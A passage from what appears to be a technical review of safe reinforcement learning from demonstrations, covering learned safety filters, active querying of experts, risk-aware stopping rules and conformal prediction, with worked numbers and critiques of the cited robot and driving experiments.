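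SafeQIL also can't help a developer answer their question about route C, because it estimates whether a state resembles the demonstrations. A road the demonstrators didn't need looks as unfamiliar as one they weren't allowed to use. An agent trained this way would be wary of C whether the prior probability of a ban was 0.5 or 0.01.

### Filters that step in at run time

The methods so far build caution into the plan or the policy. A safety filter leaves an existing controller unchanged and checks each action just before the agent takes it. The filter passes on acceptable actions and replaces any others, usually with the closest acceptable action.

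Many filters use a control barrier function, B(x), which is zero or positive in the states where the system can be kept safe. The filter allows an action only if

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where dB/dt is how fast B changes under that action and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge, but it must slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge B may not fall any further. For example, let B be a robot's distance from a forbidden line in metres, with α(B) equal to B per second. The robot may then approach at up to 5 metres per second from 5 metres away and at up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, and it can never cross.

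That robot can stop instantly, but a car can't. A car moving at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so if it is 20 metres from a wall, it hasn't crashed yet but is certain to. A useful barrier has to exclude such states as well.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, learn the barrier when nobody has written down the failures to avoid. They start with a controller that pursues the task and ignores safety. They learn a constraint by comparing the controller's filtered behaviour with the experts', use it to label new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train a neural network to learn the barrier from those labels. They rely on a proof by Qadri and colleagues that, under ideal conditions, this kind of inference finds both the failures and all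 the states from which failure is unavoidable. This is convenient for building a filter, but the result depends on the vehicle, so a lorry with weaker brakes would need a larger forbidden region than the one learned from cars.

Yang and Sibai also trained barriers on states with correct safety labels. On a simulated pendulum, these performed about as well as the barriers trained on learned labels. A simulated car crashed in 1.8 per cent of runs with the learned labels and 0.3 per cent with the correct ones. For a quadrotor, the rates were 17.1 and 1.5 per cent. When they removed a shortcut they had used to save training time, the quadrotor's rate with learned labels fell to 9.3 per cent, still about six times the rate with correct labels. The abstract calls the performance comparable, but that doesn't fit the quadrotor results, the hardest of the four tests.

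This filter does not record how uncertain each safety label is. The learned constraint gives each state a score, and a threshold turns the scores into safe and unsafe labels before barrier training begins. A state just under the threshold gets the same label as one that experts visited constantly. Yang and Sibai found the results highly sensitive to the threshold, which they set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the task. They recommend choosing it by performance on validation data, but measuring that performance requires someone who can recognise a failure.

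*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) adds a check for model uncertainty to the safety filter. The filter works on the internal, or latent, state of a learned model that predicts the outcome of each action. It intervenes if the predicted next state has a low safety value, or if the model's epistemic uncertainty about the proposed action, measured by disagreement, exceeds a threshold. During training, high disagreement counts as a failure and gets a fixed negative safety score. States that lead towards unfamiliar territory therefore also get low values, so the filter can turn the agent back before it gets there.

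Such a filter has the weaknesses of disagreement as a measure, including that models can agree on the same mistake. Its threshold also applies to one action at a time, so a series of actions that each pass can still add up to a large risk. Finally, disagreement only measures uncertainty about what will happen next. A model may accurately predict a drive down route C because it is an ordinary road, even though nobody knows whether the agent is allowed on it. To cover that case, the filter would need a second test that uses the posterior over constraints.

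Even then, the filter needs a safe action to substitute for the one it rejects. The agent at the intersection and the agent facing route C can both stand still. On a motorway, stopping may be forbidden too, so a filter that rejects every uncertain action can leave the car with no permitted action.

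## How does posterior spread show where more evidence is needed, and when there is enough?

An agent that can't tell whether an action is allowed often has to either do nothing or risk breaking a constraint. More evidence can prevent this, and the posterior helps developers decide what to collect. In the three-route example, the probability of being off limits is 0.998 for A and 0.514 for C. The answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.002 for A and 0.25 for C. The entropies are 0.02 bits and 0.999 bits. Both measures are higher for C, so the developers should ask about C.

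In active learning, a program repeatedly finds the state where the posterior has the widest spread, requests an expert's action or demonstration there, and updates the posterior. Papadimitriou and colleagues name active learning as a use of BICRL's posterior. BICRL suits active learning because it can learn from a single state and action, so an expert can answer a query by choosing a turn at one junction instead of driving a whole route.

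### Turning a doubtful state into a useful query

The spread shows that C is in doubt, but not which evidence would settle it. Another trip with B open would hardly help, because the driver will almost certainly take B whether or not C is allowed. Watching the driver on a day when B is closed would help a great deal. If the driver takes C, C is allowed. If the driver stays at home, the probability that C is off limits rises from 0.514 to 0.983 after that one day, whereas it took 163 trips with B open to pass 0.95.

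Expected information gain measures this difference as the average fall in entropy that a query will produce, given the current posterior. Assuming A is closed, the expected gain about C is roughly 0.009 bits from an ordinary trip and 0.94 bits from a trip with B closed, which is roughly a hundred times as much.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this measure to choose where each demonstration should start. They infer an unknown reward r instead of a constraint, but the formula carries over. For a starting situation ξ and existing demonstrations D, the gain is

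EIG(ξ) = E[ log P(τ | r, ξ) − log P(τ | ξ, D) ].

The program draws a reward from the posterior, simulates a demonstration τ by an expert with that reward, and compares the probability of τ under that reward with its average probability under all the sampled rewards. If every sampled reward leads to the same distribution of behaviour, the two probabilities are equal and the gain is zero, however unpredictable the behaviour is.

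Their 6 by 6 grid has a "jail" in one corner, which an agent can enter but never leave. The expert has five equally useless actions there and picks among them at random, so the entropy of its action is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the highest possible. An earlier selection rule starts demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. It therefore selected only the jail, where demonstrations provided no information. Another rule selected states with the widest spread in the estimated values of actions. It did better than random selection at first and then worse, because it kept returning to states whose uncertainty no demonstration could reduce. Selecting by expected information gain led to a narrower posterior and a better policy than either rule.

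These results come from small grids with simulated experts, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of states. Bajgar and colleagues also found that a whole trajectory was more useful than one isolated action, but less useful than an equal number of actions requested separately at well-chosen states. Which to request depends on how much effort each takes. For example, a driver can drive for several minutes in a simulator more easily than label hundreds of unrelated snapshots.

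### Choosing the start and goal of a demonstration

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) applies active learning to constraints in continuous spaces. It builds on the Gaussian process of Chou and colleagues, which learns an obstacle's edge from the places where a demonstrated path presses against it. The variance of a Gaussian process is largest far from all the data, so searching for the highest variance alone would send demonstrators to distant, empty areas. Qiu and colleagues instead draw several possible constraints from the posterior and search for high variance only along their edges.

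For each sampled constraint, the program finds the point on the edge where the posterior variance is largest. It then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them should touch the obstacle near that point. If the obstacle bulges outwards there, the program places the start and goal on either side of the bulge, on a line that cuts slightly into it. If the edge curves inwards, it places them on a line at right angles to the edge. Because the true shape is unknown, the program requests both demonstrations. It then adds the new paths to the data set and refits the Gaussian process.

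The researchers compared this with random selection. In the table, an error is a test point that the learned constraint wrongly marks as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system | Obstacle | Errors, chosen queries (%) | Errors, random queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass in the plane | Rounded diamond | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Point mass in the plane | Two ovals | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| Point mass in the plane | Hourglass | 0.44 | 3.48 |
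| Point mass in the plane | Rectangle | 2.38 | 3.08 |
| Wheeled robot | Rounded diamond | 0.04 | 2.12 |
| Wheeled robot | Two ovals | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Wheeled robot | Hourglass | 0.44 | 5.08 |
| Point mass in space | Three joined ellipsoids | 0.86 | 2.76 |
| Quadrotor | Hourglass | 0.81 | 5.77 |

Chosen queries did better than random paths in every row, and most of the difference was near the edges of the obstacles. The improvement was large for the hourglass, probably because random paths seldom get close to its narrow waist. It was smallest for the rectangle, perhaps because more data near a sharp corner doesn't help much if the kernel favours smooth shapes.

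Qiu and colleagues give one error rate per test, do not report how it varied between runs, and count dangerous errors together with merely inconvenient ones. They also tested a seven-joint robot arm, in simulation and on hardware, and report that chosen queries did better there too. They give no error rate for the arm, because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample, so the evidence is pictures of slices through that space.

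### Doubt that matters to the agent

An informative query can still waste an expert's time. Suppose B closes one day in a hundred, and the agent also makes a daily delivery, worth 8, along a private lane. The lane has a 4 per cent chance of being off limits, and a violation carries a penalty of 100. The delivery is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, so an agent that minimises expected cost makes it. The entropy is 0.24 bits for the lane and 0.999 bits for C, so a ranking by entropy puts C first.

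Ranking the questions by the value of their answers reverses the order. If the lane is off limits, finding out saves the agent a net loss of 92 on every delivery, so the answer is worth 0.04 × 92, or about 3.7 a day. If C is allowed, finding out lets the agent earn 4 on the days when B is closed, so that answer is worth 0.486 × 4 × 0.01, or about 0.02 a day. The lane is a far better subject for the first phone call, even though the developers are already 96 per cent sure that it is allowed.

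Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this idea into the choice of query, again for unknown rewards. Their program draws many rewards from the posterior and takes the policy that is best under the most probable one. For each state s and sampled reward R, it calculates the policy loss,

loss(s, R) = V*(s) − V(s),

where V*(s) is the value of the best policy under R starting from s, and V(s) is the value of the robot's own policy. It sorts the losses at each state and takes the 95th percentile, called the value at risk. The next query goes to the state with the highest value at risk.

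Ranking queries by policy loss can select different queries from ranking them by entropy. In one example, a robot moves through a small grid with unknown rewards for four colours, and every route from the rightmost cells crosses a blue cell. The reward for blue is uncertain, but no answer could change the route, so the policy loss from that uncertainty is zero. After one query on that side, the risk-aware program next selects a state beside a yellow cell, which the robot can avoid, while the entropy-based program selects another state beside a blue cell.

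On a grid with a barrier, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as risk-aware ones to bring the worst policy loss close to zero. In another test, where a person criticised trajectories the robot showed them, a method based on information gain learned more per query than the risk-aware method. However, it took 866 seconds to choose each query, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method. When random queries were already informative, risk-aware selection improved on them only slightly.

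When the ranking is used for safety constraints, the set of policies in the comparison should include refusing the task. Asking about blue was of little use because the robot had to cross it anyway. But if the question were whether blue cells are forbidden, the robot could also choose not to set out, so the answer would matter a great deal.

### What an exploration guarantee covers

In the methods described so far, someone places the expert in the right state. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) considers an agent that must travel to a state to learn about it. At each step, the agent observes where its action leads and which action an expert would take in its current state. The agent knows the reward but must estimate the transition probabilities and the expert's policy from these observations.

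Several constraints usually explain the same expert, so Yue and colleagues try to recover the whole set of feasible cost functions. They sort the possible actions in each state into three groups, based on the expert's choice and the reward:

- If the expert sometimes takes an action, it costs no more than the expert's behaviour as a whole.
- If the expert never takes an action that would earn more reward, the action must cost more than the expert's behaviour.
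- If the expert never takes an action that would earn no more reward, there is no reason to give it an extra cost.

The error in the estimated cost of an action shrinks roughly with 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried it. The exploration strategy BEAR uses the current error bound as a reward, so the agent seeks out the states and actions whose costs are least certain. A refinement, PCSE, considers only policies that might be optimal, so the agent doesn't explore states that no good policy would visit.

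With a probability of at least 1 − δ, BEAR reaches a chosen tolerance κ after a number of samples n that satisfies

n ≤ Õ( σ² × states × actions / ((1 − γ)² κ²) ).

The symbol Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The factor σ grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and is larger when the smallest reward advantage is small, that is, when breaking the constraint would gain the expert very little. Once the tolerance is reached, every cost function in the true set has a close match in the estimated set, and vice versa. Two cost functions are close if they assign nearly the same total expected cost to an optimal policy.

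The guarantee is valuable because it covers the choice of data as well as the inference, but it can require a very large number of samples. For a grid with 49 states and four actions, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, γ at 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and a smallest advantage of 0.1, the formula gives about 24 trillion samples with the hidden terms set to 1. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies that by more than a million. These are worst-case bounds, and the agents in the experiments learned from far fewer samples. In four stochastic grid worlds, PCSE needed the fewest samples of six exploration strategies, which included random exploration and maximum entropy. It also worked in a continuous maze.

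More importantly for safety, the guarantee covers only constraints that affect the expert's behaviour. C earns less than B, so while B is open, C belongs to the third group, and a hard constraint learned in this way leaves C open. The guarantee could hold exactly even if C were off limits. In two of Yue and colleagues' grids, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones because some of the true ones made no difference to the best route. The developers could fix this for C if they thought to include a state in which B is closed and could observe an expert there.

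### Gathering evidence without causing harm

Evidence is often most needed in places where the agent may not be allowed to go. BEAR and PCSE collect it by sending the agent there. PCSE even favours high-reward states, because constraints are likely to lie where the expert has passed up a reward. It limits the estimated cost of exploration, but the limit is very loose at first. With costs of at most 1 per step and γ at 0.9, no policy can have a total discounted cost above 10, but the initial limit is more than 40. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road the agent would be free to break the constraint in order to learn it.

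An expert who knows the constraint is a safer source of evidence, though a query can still place the expert in an unsafe state. Qiu and colleagues' program requires the start and goal to be safe under the sampled constraint and to have a minimum probability of being safe under the whole posterior, set at 0.55 for most of these points and 0.3 for some. (The formula as printed gives the probability that the point is unsafe, presumably because a minus sign is missing.) The researchers often replace these requirements with penalties to help the optimiser find a solution. A start inside the obstacle only wastes a query in simulation, but on real hardware a person should check each proposed start before anyone moves the arm there. If that person rejects a start because it is inside the shelf, the rejection would itself be useful evidence.

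Other queries don't require anyone to visit the state. In one type used by Brown and colleagues' program, a person is given a description of a state and says which action they would take there. In the other type, the robot performs a trajectory for the person to criticize. That trajectory starts from the state with the highest risk, so it should be run in a simulator. A developer can also ask directly whether C is allowed, which would yield nearly a full bit of information if the answer is reliable.

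If nobody knows the answer and the agent has to find out by trial, it does better to approach the limit from the safe side. Trying an action with a 50 per cent chance of being forbidden yields 1 bit of information, while trying one with a 1 per cent chance yields only 0.08 bits. But about 12 of these safer trials, each settling a separate question, would yield the same total with a 12 per cent chance of any violation, rather than 50. That risk may be acceptable if a violation means a scraped bumper. If a single violation could kill someone, 12 per cent is far too high, and the agent should not test the limit by trial.

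### Stopping when the possible loss is small

No query removes all the doubt, so the developers need a rule for when to stop. Brown and colleagues' program stops querying once the value at risk is below a chosen threshold in every state. If the threshold is set at, say, 5 per cent of the best possible return, the developers can say with high confidence that the robot's expected return is within 5 per cent of the optimum, provided that the posterior is right. This rule is better than stopping at a fixed number of demonstrations or a fixed entropy, because it doesn't require more queries to resolve doubt that makes no difference to the policy.

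In a test of the bound, a robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon when setting a table. Over 100 trials, the 95 per cent bound stayed above the worst placement error in 200 test arrangements, and it tightened as the robot received more demonstrations. The preferences and demonstrations were synthetic and came from the same family of rewards that the robot used for inference, which made the test easier than setting a table in a real dining room.

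Value at risk is the wrong measure for rare, severe violations. The private lane is allowed in 96 per cent of the posterior, so the 95th percentile of the sampled losses is zero whether the penalty is 100 or a million. The program would therefore stop without querying the lane. Conditional value at risk averages the worst 5 per cent of the losses, which gives 0.8 × 92, or about 74, and would keep the lane at the top of the list.

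### Confidence-aware inference

With confidence-aware ICRL, the method of Subramanian and colleagues, developers start by choosing how confident they want to be. The method then returns a constraint intended to be at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. If the constraint is too strict for the agent to do its job, there are not yet enough demonstrations, and the developers collect more.

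The method uses a Beta distribution to represent the doubt about φ(τ), the fraction of people who would judge trajectory τ safe. For a confidence level λ, it uses the value φ*(τ) that satisfies

P( φ(τ) ≥ φ*(τ) ) = λ,

which is the 1 − λ quantile of the distribution. At 90 per cent confidence, Beta(7, 3) gives φ* = 0.51 and the narrower Beta(70, 30), which has the same mean, gives 0.64. The same average opinion therefore leads to a stricter constraint when less evidence supports it. At 30 per cent confidence, the wider distribution gives 0.79, so the constraint is looser than the average would make it.

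(The paper's driving example has this the wrong way round. It describes a 90 per cent confident gap d as one that the true minimum gap equals or exceeds 90 per cent of the time. A car that kept only that gap would usually be too close. The learned gap has to be the larger of the two.)

A neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration. Each comparison produces two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional votes for "feasible" and "infeasible", and the votes set the two parameters of the Beta distribution. The number of demonstrations therefore directly affects the distribution, which it didn't in variational ICRL. If each parameter is 1 plus the sum of its votes, as the paper suggests, then five demonstrations can't raise φ* above 0.68 at 90 per cent confidence, even if every vote is for "feasible". With 100 demonstrations, the limit is 0.98.

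Below that ceiling, the link between the spread and the evidence is weaker. Training replaces the usual single estimate in the maximum-entropy likelihood with φ*, a quantile of the Beta distribution, and no other feature of the distribution enters the objective. Beta(70, 53) has a mean of 0.57 and, like Beta(7, 3), a 10 per cent quantile of about 0.51, so the two would receive the same score despite representing very different beliefs. A flexible enough network could also return the same φ* at every confidence level by shifting the rest of the distribution. The confidence level did affect the results in practice, but the objective doesn't ensure that a 90 per cent setting produces 90 per cent confidence.

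### The test of whether the demonstrations suffice

The developers choose a confidence level and a minimum reward. They infer the constraint at that confidence level, train a policy under it, and measure the policy's reward. If the reward meets the minimum, they have enough demonstrations. If it doesn't, they can add demonstrations and run the method again, which they expect to loosen the constraint, or they can accept a lower confidence level.

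This test is practical because developers can stop collecting data once the agent can do its job. But it measures whether the constraint is loose enough to be useful, not how well developers know the true limit. An easy task can pass with very few demonstrations. If the true constraint rules out the desired reward, an accurate method will fail however many demonstrations the developers collect, and only a constraint that is too loose can pass.

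Repeating the test creates a further bias. The developers stop at the first constraint that allows enough reward, and a mistakenly loose constraint is more likely to allow it. If ten successive constraints each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being too loose, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one was too loose. The real figure would be lower because successive data sets overlap, but confidence in the constraint that finally passes may still be less than 90 per cent.

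Repetition also takes a lot of computation. The method compares every trajectory the agent produces in training with every demonstration, and the experiments on simulated robots took an average of 80 hours on a machine with two high-end graphics processors.

### What the experiments found

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method in seven domains, five with simulated robots and two with motorway driving, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the robots' movements. They compared the method with the same four that Xu and Liu used for comparison.

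With confidence set at 70 per cent, the violation rate fell below 30 per cent on every robot except the pendulum, where all the methods performed poorly. Confidence-aware ICRL also collected more reward than the other methods during training, and it did better on both motorway tasks. Most of the differences were statistically significant. The experiments were repeated 50 times, which makes the evidence much firmer than the three or four training runs behind many results in the field.

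The researchers then varied the number of demonstrations for the walking robot, with confidence at 80 per cent. The violation rate eventually fell below 20 per cent with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. When they raised the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200, the minimum number of demonstrations needed also rose. More demonstrations increased the reward on the other robots too, but the pendulum's violation rate stayed high.

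In another experiment with the walker, Subramanian and colleagues used 150 demonstrations throughout and set the confidence at 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Higher confidence reduced both the violation rate and the reward, so the setting controls how cautious the agent is. They found the best balance between safety and reward at 70 to 80 per cent.

### Whether a 30 per cent violation rate supports 70 per cent confidence

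A confidence of 70 per cent means a 70 per cent probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. The violation rate is the share of trajectories in which the agent breaks the true constraint. Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30 per cent as agreeing with a confidence of 70 per cent, but the two numbers needn't match, as four invented cases show.

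| Runs with a strict enough constraint (%) | Violations in those runs (%) | Violations in the other runs (%) | Overall violation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 24 |
| 0 | – | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 35 | – | 35 |

In the third case, the learned constraint is too loose every time, but the agent seldom has a reason to use the extra room. In the last case, the constraint is always strict enough, but the agent still violates it because of noise or a badly trained policy. A test that compares the violation rate with 30 per cent would accept the third case and reject the last. Likewise, the pendulum's high violation rate doesn't prove that its learned constraint was too loose.

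The confidence also applies to only one trajectory at a time. The definition of φ* requires the learned value for a given trajectory to be strict enough with probability λ, but a claim about the whole constraint requires the values for all trajectories to be strict enough at once. As with the risks of separate steps in a trajectory, this joint probability depends on how correlated the errors are, and the method does not calculate it.

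The paper doesn't prove that the stated confidence is correct, and it lists as a limitation that a policy learned this way may still violate the true constraint, but an appendix reports a calibration test. For each robot, the researchers simulated 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories, sorted them into five bins by the network's estimated probability of feasibility, and compared that probability with the accuracy in each bin. Confidence-aware ICRL had a smaller average discrepancy than variational ICRL on four robots and a similar one on the pendulum.

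That test checks whether the network distinguishes feasible trajectories from infeasible ones and assigns them suitable probabilities. It doesn't test the 70 per cent confidence, which concerns the constraint. If the stated probability is φ*, a good score would be slightly puzzling, because φ* is meant to fall below the best estimate at 70 per cent confidence.

The researchers could have tested this directly with the 50 repetitions. They knew the robots' true limits, so they could have calculated the share of repetitions in which the learned constraint forbade everything beyond the limit, and compared it with 70 per cent.

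## How can a stated level of confidence be checked?

A method's coverage is the share of repetitions in which the learned constraint is strict enough. Coverage differs from the posterior probability of a particular constraint.

In the example of a drone crossing a wall, every height between 1 and 5 metres was equally likely, so flying at 4.8 metres was safe with probability 0.95. This is a credible statement, which gives a probability for this wall, given the model and the data. Coverage is how often such statements are true over many walls. If wall heights really are spread evenly between 1 and 5 metres, the drone clears 95 per cent of them. In a town where they are spread evenly between 4 and 5 metres, it clears only 80 per cent, although the calculation still gives 0.95.

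Good coverage doesn't make each statement credible. A method could ignore the demonstrations, forbid everything on 95 roads in 100 and forbid nothing on the other five. Its constraints would be strict enough at least 95 per cent of the time, but anyone who saw it forbid nothing could tell that answer was worthless.

### Coverage tests with known constraints

To measure coverage, researchers need tasks whose true constraint they know. They hide the constraint from the method, collect demonstrations, and check whether the method's stated bound contains the true constraint, then repeat this with new constraints. The number of constraints matters more than the number of states. If a method puts an obstacle in the wrong place, it will also misjudge hundreds of neighbouring states, so 10,000 states from one map test the obstacle's location only once.

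Even a test on 50 constraints gives only a rough estimate of a method's coverage. A method with true coverage of 90 per cent would succeed on 41 to 49 of them about 97 per cent of the time, but one with true coverage of 80 per cent would also succeed on at least 41 about 44 per cent of the time.

The result also depends on where the test constraints come from. If researchers draw them from the method's own prior and simulate experts who behave exactly as the method assumes, an exact posterior has the right coverage by construction. Such a test can expose a bad approximation or a bug, but not a bad prior or a wrong model of the expert. To test the prior and the expert model, someone else has to choose the constraints, and people have to provide the demonstrations.

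### Reliability diagrams and misleading averages

If a method gives the probability that each state is allowed, a reliability diagram can compare these probabilities with the outcomes. Researchers sort held-out states into bins by stated probability, then plot each bin's share of allowed states against its average stated probability. If the method is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of states in each bin. Here is an invented example with 1,000 states.

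| Stated probability of being allowed | States | Share really allowed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.04. But an agent that enters only states with a stated probability of at least 0.9 will use only the last row, where the real risk is 10 per cent, twice the stated 5 per cent. The measure also treats errors in both directions alike, although the error in the first row does less harm because it makes the agent too cautious. Since 840 of the 1,000 states are allowed, even a useless model that gives every state a probability of 0.84 has a calibration error of zero.

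Averages can also hide poor coverage in some states. Suppose a method's bounds hold 92 per cent of the time in 95 per cent of the states, but only 52 per cent of the time in the rest. The average is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90, so the method passes a test at 90 per cent. If the weak 5 per cent of states lie along the edge of the constraint, where the fastest routes run, an agent might spend half its time there. For that agent, the bounds would hold only 72 per cent of the time. Researchers can find this problem by testing the states near the edge separately, if they have enough held-out cases there.

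### Conformal prediction

A calibration test can show that a stated bound is too narrow, and conformal prediction uses the same kind of held-out cases to work out how much to widen it. For example, developers who have inferred the minimum following distance on 19 roads where they also know the true one could use those roads to set a bound that holds on a new road with 90 per cent probability.

1. For each road, they calculate a score, which here is the true distance minus the inferred one. A positive score means that the inferred distance was too short.
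2. They sort the N scores and take the one at position k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 19 and ε = 0.1, this is the 18th smallest. Say it is 4 metres.
3. On the new road, they add 4 metres to the inferred distance.

The reasoning needs no model of drivers or roads. If the new road is like the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the original scores. A poor inference method doesn't invalidate the bound, but it produces larger scores and so a larger margin. With 19 roads, the developers can ask for a confidence level of at most 95 per cent. For 99 per cent, they need at least 99 roads.

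The 90 per cent is an average over possible sets of 19 roads as well as over new roads. For one particular set, the true coverage may be higher or lower. If the scores are independent and have no ties, there is about an 8 per cent chance that the developers get a margin that covers fewer than 80 per cent of new roads. The guarantee also allows the 92-and-52 pattern, because it doesn't require 90 per cent coverage on every type of road. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) warns that a conformal set for a system's future state contains that state with the stated probability, but may look very different from the full set of states the system can reach.

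### A test with a robot arm and a bottle of rice

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used conformal prediction on a real robot arm holding an opaque bottle over a plate. The constraint was not to spill more than five grains of rice. A learned model predicted the next 16 steps, and a classifier trained on labelled examples estimated the probability of a spill. If that probability was too high, the arm switched to a fallback plan.

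The camera couldn't show whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A second model, which also used a touch sensor on the arm's finger, made this mistake only once.

Kim and colleagues then used 50 recorded spills to set each model's threshold, aiming to let through no more than 12 per cent of the pours that would spill. This gave thresholds of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. They tested each model on 50 full bottles and 50 empty ones.

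| Model | Full bottles poured (%) | Empty bottles poured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14 | 18 |
| Camera and touch | 14 | 60 |

Both models let through 14 per cent of the spills, close to the target of 12. With 50 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 6 to 27 per cent, so the true rate could be twice the target. The calibration made the camera-only model about as safe as the better model, but only because it usually stopped the camera-only model from pouring, even when the bottle was empty.

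The test conditions also suited the method. The same controller produced the calibration spills and the test movements. The researchers ended each run as soon as the fallback took over, so the fallback's actions never affected the results.

### When the agent changes its own data

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) points out that because the main theorems depend on exchangeability, the guarantee isn't entirely distribution-free, although people often describe it that way.

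An agent can break the assumption by pursuing its reward. Suppose the widened following distance is too short on 10 per cent of roads. An agent that can choose its road will prefer those with a short required distance, because it can drive faster there, and these include the roads where the widened distance is too short. In the worst case, the agent drives only on roads where it is too short, so the bound never holds during deployment even though it has 90 per cent coverage across all roads.

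Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, show this happening. In their method, a person watches a robot and stops each run when it becomes unsafe, and the state at that moment is recorded as an error. A new state counts as suspect if it is within a set distance of a recorded error, and conformal prediction sets that distance. A refined version also considers how close the nearest safe state is. Successive states in a run depend on one another, but each run supplies at most one error, so the errors are independent. The researchers repeated the procedure 1,000 times on synthetic data, with 30 recorded errors and a coverage target of 90 per cent. The average coverage was between the theoretical limits of 90 and about 96 per cent.

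Next, they used the suspect region to improve a simulated quadcopter's controller, which had crashed in 52 per cent of its flights. When they constrained the controller to avoid the region, it still crashed in 32 per cent, with crashes concentrated near the corners of obstacles. By design, the region covered none of these new errors, as the 90 per cent guarantee applied only to the old controller's errors.

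In an alternative that worked better, the quadcopter kept the old controller until its planned path entered the suspect region, then switched to a backup that steered towards earlier safe flights. Up to the switch, the data came from the same source as before. The crash rate in 50 flights fell to 14 per cent. It would have been about 5 per cent (0.1 × 52) if only missed warnings had caused crashes. Feldman and colleagues report that the rate came close to such an estimate over a larger set of tests, but they describe it as a heuristic because nothing guarantees that the backup is safe.

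They also bound how far coverage can fall when the distribution of errors changes. The fall is at most about 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. With 25 recorded errors, a d of 0.1 could lower a 95 per cent guarantee to about 77 per cent. (The printed inequality is reversed, but the proof makes the intended direction clear.) In their simulations, the warning system coped well when collisions with different pillars became more or less common, provided that the calibration data included both kinds. When the data omitted one kind, the miss rate rose as that kind became more frequent.

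### Correcting for the change

If developers know how the conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration cases. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains the standard method. If a type of road is three times as common in deployment as in calibration, its cases count three times as much when the developers take the quantile. With the correct weights, the coverage guarantee holds again.

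A trajectory's weight depends on how much more probable the new policy makes it than the old one did. If the new policy makes each action in a 100-step trajectory 5 per cent more probable, its weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, so a few trajectories can dominate the calculation. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that the difficulty of evaluating such quantities, especially in high-dimensional spaces, has held back the use of these methods.

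Repeated updates make this harder, because each policy depends on data that earlier policies collected. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes the resulting observations as dependent and generally not exchangeable. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction extends to any joint distribution of the data, but they call the most general version "exceedingly impractical to compute". They derive workable algorithms for particular cases and test them on synthetic problems.

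Another option is to adjust the margin while the agent runs. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, do this for a safety filter that hands control to a learned backup policy when an action looks unsafe. At each step, the filter predicts the safety value of an action, and one step later it compares the prediction with an updated value. An error occurs if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin. The filter then changes its working error rate αₜ by

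αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, λ is a learning rate, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ means a wider margin. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so it takes four successes to offset one error. This pushes the long-run error rate towards one in five without any assumption of exchangeability.

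The guarantee is weak for short runs. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the formula in the paper bounds the average error rate to within 17/T of the target after T steps. That allows an error rate of up to 37 per cent over 100 steps, and just under 22 per cent over 1,000. The errors could also all occur when the car is closest to an obstacle.

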